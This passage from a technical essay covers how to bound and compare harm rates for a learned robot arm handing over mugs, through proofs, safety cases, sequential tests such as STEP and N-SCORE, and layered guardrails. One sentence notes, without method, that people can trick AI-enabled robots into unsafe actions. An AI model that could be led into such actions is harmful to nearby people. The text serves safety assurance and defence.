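Some results may also remain valid after an update. New policy weights don't change the brakes, so the developer may not have to repeat every braking test, whereas a direct test has to be repeated in full for the new version. For a bound near half a percent, this saves little time, since 600 handovers at two minutes each take only 20 hours. It matters more for tighter bounds, or when people have to take part in the trials.

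Reusing a result requires more than unchanged hardware, because a new policy can put the same hardware in different situations. Let $W$ be the largest factor by which the new policy makes any situation more common. If the chance of failure within each situation stays the same, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(A)\ \le\ W\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(A)$$

With $W=2$, the bound of 1.23 percent becomes 2.45 percent. If the new policy enters situations the old one never reached, $W$ is infinite and the old tests give no bound.

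For example, the old policy may always have approached the hand from the front, while the new one reaches across the person's forearm in 4 percent of handovers and hides the hand from the camera. If the distance is wrong in half of these cases, the assumption fails in 2 percent of handovers, more than three times the old bound. Six hundred clean tests of frontal approaches couldn't have shown this. The new network might also need more computing time and delay the braking command.

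The developer can prevent some of these problems by making the filter block situations outside the tested set, such as a forearm between the camera and the hand. The developer can also run the new policy with a dummy hand, measure how often the policy leaves the tested set, and add that rate to the sum. $W$ still has to account for changes within the set.

These checks should happen before the new weights reach any robot. Gao and colleagues require new weights to be validated before release, and they treat activation on a robot as a separate step from release. A safeguard designed to work with many policies, such as Beaudin and colleagues' X-Safe, helps at this stage because the developer can keep it while replacing the policy. However, X-Safe's bound still depends on which actions the new policy chooses.

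### Recording the argument in a safety case

An argument like this is easy to misquote. "We have proved that the arm stops in time" leaves out the resting hand, the 600 tests and the 1.23 percent. A safety case keeps them together. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the mug arm, part of it could look like this:

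| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm hits a resting hand before stopping in at most 1.23 percent of handovers, with 95 percent confidence |
| Argument | The proof shows that this requires a distance error above 2 cm or a braking delay above 50 ms, so the two failure rates add up |
| Evidence | The checked proof, 600 recordings from a motion tracker and 600 timed stops |
| Assumptions | The hand rests, the base stays in place, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the filter checks every command, and later handovers resemble the tested ones |

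A critic can now challenge a particular entry, such as the assumption of a resting hand, which is the obvious weakness because people often move their hands during a handover. The developer then has to limit the claim to situations where the assumption holds, replace the proof, or add a term for moving hands.

Kim and colleagues' survey discusses two frameworks for preparing a safety case, UL 4600 and AMLAS. UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, mainly for self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case with explicit claims, arguments and evidence, and lists topics the case must address. It does not set an acceptable harm rate, so a safety case that honestly reports a rate of 1.23 percent could be well constructed even though the arm is too unsafe to buy.

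AMLAS covers the part of the system that uses machine learning. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and developers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem.

The second stage turns a general requirement into something engineers can measure. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the neural network, this becomes a rule that every box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. This rule alone is not enough, because a network that misses a pedestrian draws no box and so doesn't break it. The mug arm's 2-centimetre limit has the same gap and needs a separate limit on how often the camera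 misses a hand.

AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk, as given. Its first template records the assumption that developers have assigned the right requirements to the learned component, and leaves the justification to the safety case for the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, the eight-stage companion guidance for that larger case.

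Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset, especially classification. A VLA trained by behaviour cloning also uses supervised learning, but unlike a classifier's output, its actions change the next image it receives. After a small error, the policy can reach situations that appear in neither the training data nor a test set of human demonstrations. The verification stage for the mug arm would therefore need complete rollouts.

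*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that learn by trial and error. The reward function influences which situations such a policy explores, so the stages for data and training overlap. The paper uses a delivery vehicle driving to a goal as its example and leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

Published safety cases for learned systems are mostly about driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) uses a driving model called SimLingo as its example and cites SMIRK, an earlier pedestrian-braking system with a complete published safety case. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes case studies of robotic grasping in space and of a handover between a robot and a person, but machine learning is not central to either. The main hazard in the handover is a mismatch in hand position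 or pressure, which is nearly the same problem the mug arm has. A complete public safety case for a learned manipulation policy is hard to find, though companies may have private ones.

### When two claims can be ranked

A safety case also makes it easier to see whether two claims are comparable. One claim is at least as strong as another if it covers every harmful event, situation and unit of exposure that the other covers, relies on no additional assumptions, and gives an equal or lower bound with equal or higher confidence. For example, if everything else is the same, a claim that the arm applies more than 20 newtons in at most 1 percent of handovers is stronger than a claim that it applies more than 30 newtons in at most 1 percent, because every handover above 30 newtons is also above 20.

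Containment is less simple for the operating domain, because a formal claim about all mugs covers every full mug, while a statistical claim about all mugs covers only the average. If at most 1 percent of all handovers are harmful and one in ten involves a full mug, up to 10 percent of handovers with full mugs could be harmful. The statistical claim about all mugs therefore does not imply that at most 5 percent of handovers with full mugs are harmful.

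Published numbers often differ in several of these respects at once. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, reports that 23.90 percent of all rollouts completed the task while violating the assigned safety requirement. The table lists this result alongside the two bounds for the mug arm and the measured collision rate for X-Safe.

| Claim | Event | Counted per | Where it applies | Figure |
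|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mug arm, direct test | Arm hits a resting hand before stopping | Handover | Physical arm, stated domain | At most 0.50%, with 95% confidence |
| B. Mug arm, sum of assumption failures | Same as A | Handover | Same as A | At most 1.23%, with 95% confidence |
| C. X-Safe | Collision with an obstacle | Time step | Simulated bin of cans | 0.04% observed |
| D. SafeStage | Task completed with a safety violation | Rollout | The benchmark's scenarios | 23.90% observed |

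Claim A is stronger than claim B because it gives a lower bound for the same event and doesn't depend on the proof. None of the other five pairs can be ranked.

C isn't necessarily the strongest claim, even though it has the smallest number in the table, because its 0.04 percent is a share of time steps rather than episodes. In an episode of 200 time steps, that rate means an average of 0.08 steps in collision. Up to 8 percent of episodes could then include a collision if each collision lasted one step, or up to 0.4 percent if each lasted 20.

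Claim D leaves out violations in failed rollouts, so a policy that never completed a task would have a total of zero. The total also doesn't show when violations happen, so two policies with the same total could need different repairs. *SafeStage* distinguishes violations before the robot moves the target object, during transport and after placement. The first stage was the hardest for every policy tested.

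Some claims that use the word "safety" do not concern a harmful event. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) proposes an "execution guarantee", which promises the maximum task success from a particular region of states, despite minor changes while the robot runs. This could help a robot decide whether to start a task. But a successful rollout can still injure someone, so the guarantee can't be ranked against a bound on harm.

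Even ordinary success rates are rarely comparable across papers. Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on dexterous hands state a success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. One criterion requires the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second in simulation. A 90 percent success rate on the second test could represent a worse grasp than 60 percent on the first.

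### Testing which policy is better

The most reliable way to rank two policies is to test them under the same conditions with the same definition of success or harm. The usual method is a batch test, which fixes the number of trials in advance, so the tester can't add more if the result is unclear.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP, which lets the tester check for a winner after every pair of trials. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of wrongly declaring a winner, such as 5 percent. STEP spreads that 5 percent evenly over the trials, so with a maximum of 500, it allots 0.01 percentage points to each one.

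For every trial count, the software calculates which combinations of successes are convincing enough to stop testing. It includes as many combinations as possible while keeping the chance of a false winner within the amount allowed so far. If neither policy has won by the last trial, the result is undecided.

In a hardware test of towel folding, one version of a policy succeeded in 56 percent of trials and a later version in 92 percent. STEP needed 19 trials of each version to detect the difference when the maximum number of trials was set at 50, and only 23 when it was set at 500.

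Smaller differences were much harder to detect. One policy put a carrot on a plate in 68 percent of trials when distracting objects were less common, and in 59 percent when they were more common. After 100 trials in each setting, STEP could not rule out chance as the cause of this difference. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would take about 500.

They also compared two policies on three simulated tasks, allowing a 1 percent chance of error on each. Adding these chances, as with the proof's assumptions, gives at most a 3 percent chance of wrongly declaring one policy better on at least one task. STEP needed 392 trials per policy, about 30 percent fewer than the two other sequential tests.

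STEP accepts only success or failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit and continuous measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with an evidence score $X_0=1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right]$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the results of the new and old policies, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software sets using earlier trials. As in the sequential test of a single policy's harm rate, the tester can stop once the evidence score reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. If $\xi_n$ is 0.5, the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one scores 0.5, the evidence score is multiplied by 1.2. Seventeen such pairs in a row would take it past 20.

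Snyder and colleagues report that sequential tests save up to 70 percent of the trials in a batch test. That figure comes from five simulated tasks with partial credit, where N-SCORE used 598 trials instead of 2,000. On hardware it used 286 instead of 500, a saving of 43 percent. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the sequential tests saved 25 to 35 percent in simulation and 16 to 25 percent on hardware. These percentages depend on the batch size, which Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary for the hardware tests. For example, a test that decides after 20 trials would appear to save 90 percent if the planned batch was 200.

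### Why harm needs more trials than success

The number of trials for a batch comparison depends on the two rates $p_1$ and $p_0$. For a 5 percent two-sided test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula is

$$n \approx \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates and $n$ is the number of trials for each policy.

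| Comparison | Trials per policy | Time for both policies at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 60% against 70% success | About 356 | About 24 hours |
| 1% against 0.5% harm | About 4,700 | About 310 hours |
| 0.1% against 0.05% harm | About 47,000 | About 3,100 hours |

At these harm rates, 356 handovers would produce about four harmful events with one policy and two with the other. Chance could easily reverse a difference that small, even though halving the harm rate sounds like a larger improvement than raising success from 60 to 70 percent.

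Sequential testing reduces the work much less here. When harm is recorded as yes or no, both handovers in nearly every pair are harmless, and these ties don't change N-SCORE's evidence. Only about one pair in 67 favours either policy. Even with the best possible $\xi_n$, N-SCORE would need about 3,500 handovers per policy on average to show that a harm rate of 0.5 percent is better than one of 1 percent. Comparing average forces could be faster, but a policy with a lower average force can still produce more of the rare, hard shoves.

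A developer who only needs to show that harm is below a fixed limit needs fewer handovers. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, about 2,000 handovers give an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it is below 1 percent. This is less than half the number needed for each policy in the comparison. A buyer may also find it more useful to know that harm stays below a stated limit than that the new version is safer than the old one.

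### What to require before deployment

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should carry the most weight. Some want components simple enough to verify, such as FEARL's small safety module. The developer can keep the module's certificate when the large policy changes, but the robot can still cause harm in ways the certified rules don't cover.

In their paper on modular guardrails, Kim and colleagues argue that robots in open-ended settings need several independent protections at run time. One layer monitors perception, planning and control for signs of risk. Another can reject a plan or change a motor command, and the policy can't bypass it. They point out that a physical safety filter cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a model that can recognize this danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. They also object to relying on safety training alone. As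 *VLSA* pointed out, such training enforces no limit at run time.

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) also call for layered, context-aware guardrails, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Ordinary trials miss this additional risk because test cases drawn from normal use contain few deliberate attempts to cause harm.

How much several guardrails reduce risk depends on whether they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of dangerous handovers will both miss only 1 percent if their failures are independent, but they may miss the same 10 percent if they use the same camera. Adding failure rates, as in the mug arm's proof, doesn't require independence, but multiplying them does. False alarms also add up, so five monitors that each stop 3.9 percent of good handovers could together stop almost one in five.

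Other researchers emphasise testing the complete system. Snyder and colleagues argue that developers have to measure whether a new dataset or network design improves a policy, because nobody can work it out from first principles. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, warn against evaluating components in isolation, because an early error changes what later components receive. They cite a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception system misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull the car over instead of keeping it stopped. Pulling over is normally a cautious response, so the car could have passed a separate test of that manoeuvre.

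Broad testing can reveal such interactions, but it can't demonstrate very low harm rates quickly enough to keep up with frequent updates. The guardrail proposal overlaps with the case for verifiable components, since Kim and colleagues want each guardrail to be independently verifiable. The remaining disagreement is about hazards that no formula describes, and about how much testing of the complete robot should stay mandatory when its parts have certificates.

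The evidence a buyer requires should depend on the hazard. For collisions and excessive force, which are measurable and whose physics is reasonably well understood, a buyer of the mug arm should ask for a proof and tests of its assumptions. For hot tea, the buyer should ask how often the monitor misses a full mug and what the arm does after an alarm. Tests of complete handovers on hardware should remain mandatory in both cases, because the list of assumptions may be incomplete. After an update, the developer should repeat some of these handover tests even if every certificate still holds.

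If the evidence about a hazard is too weak, the developer can also restrict what the arm does. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a nuclear-inspection case in which the sector's requirements already constrain the use of machine learning. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a robot in the field should often decline to run a policy when it can't guarantee safety, even though this lowers its performance score. A mug-handling arm without adequate evidence about scalds could still be sold for use with empty mugs, provided it reliably refuses full ones.
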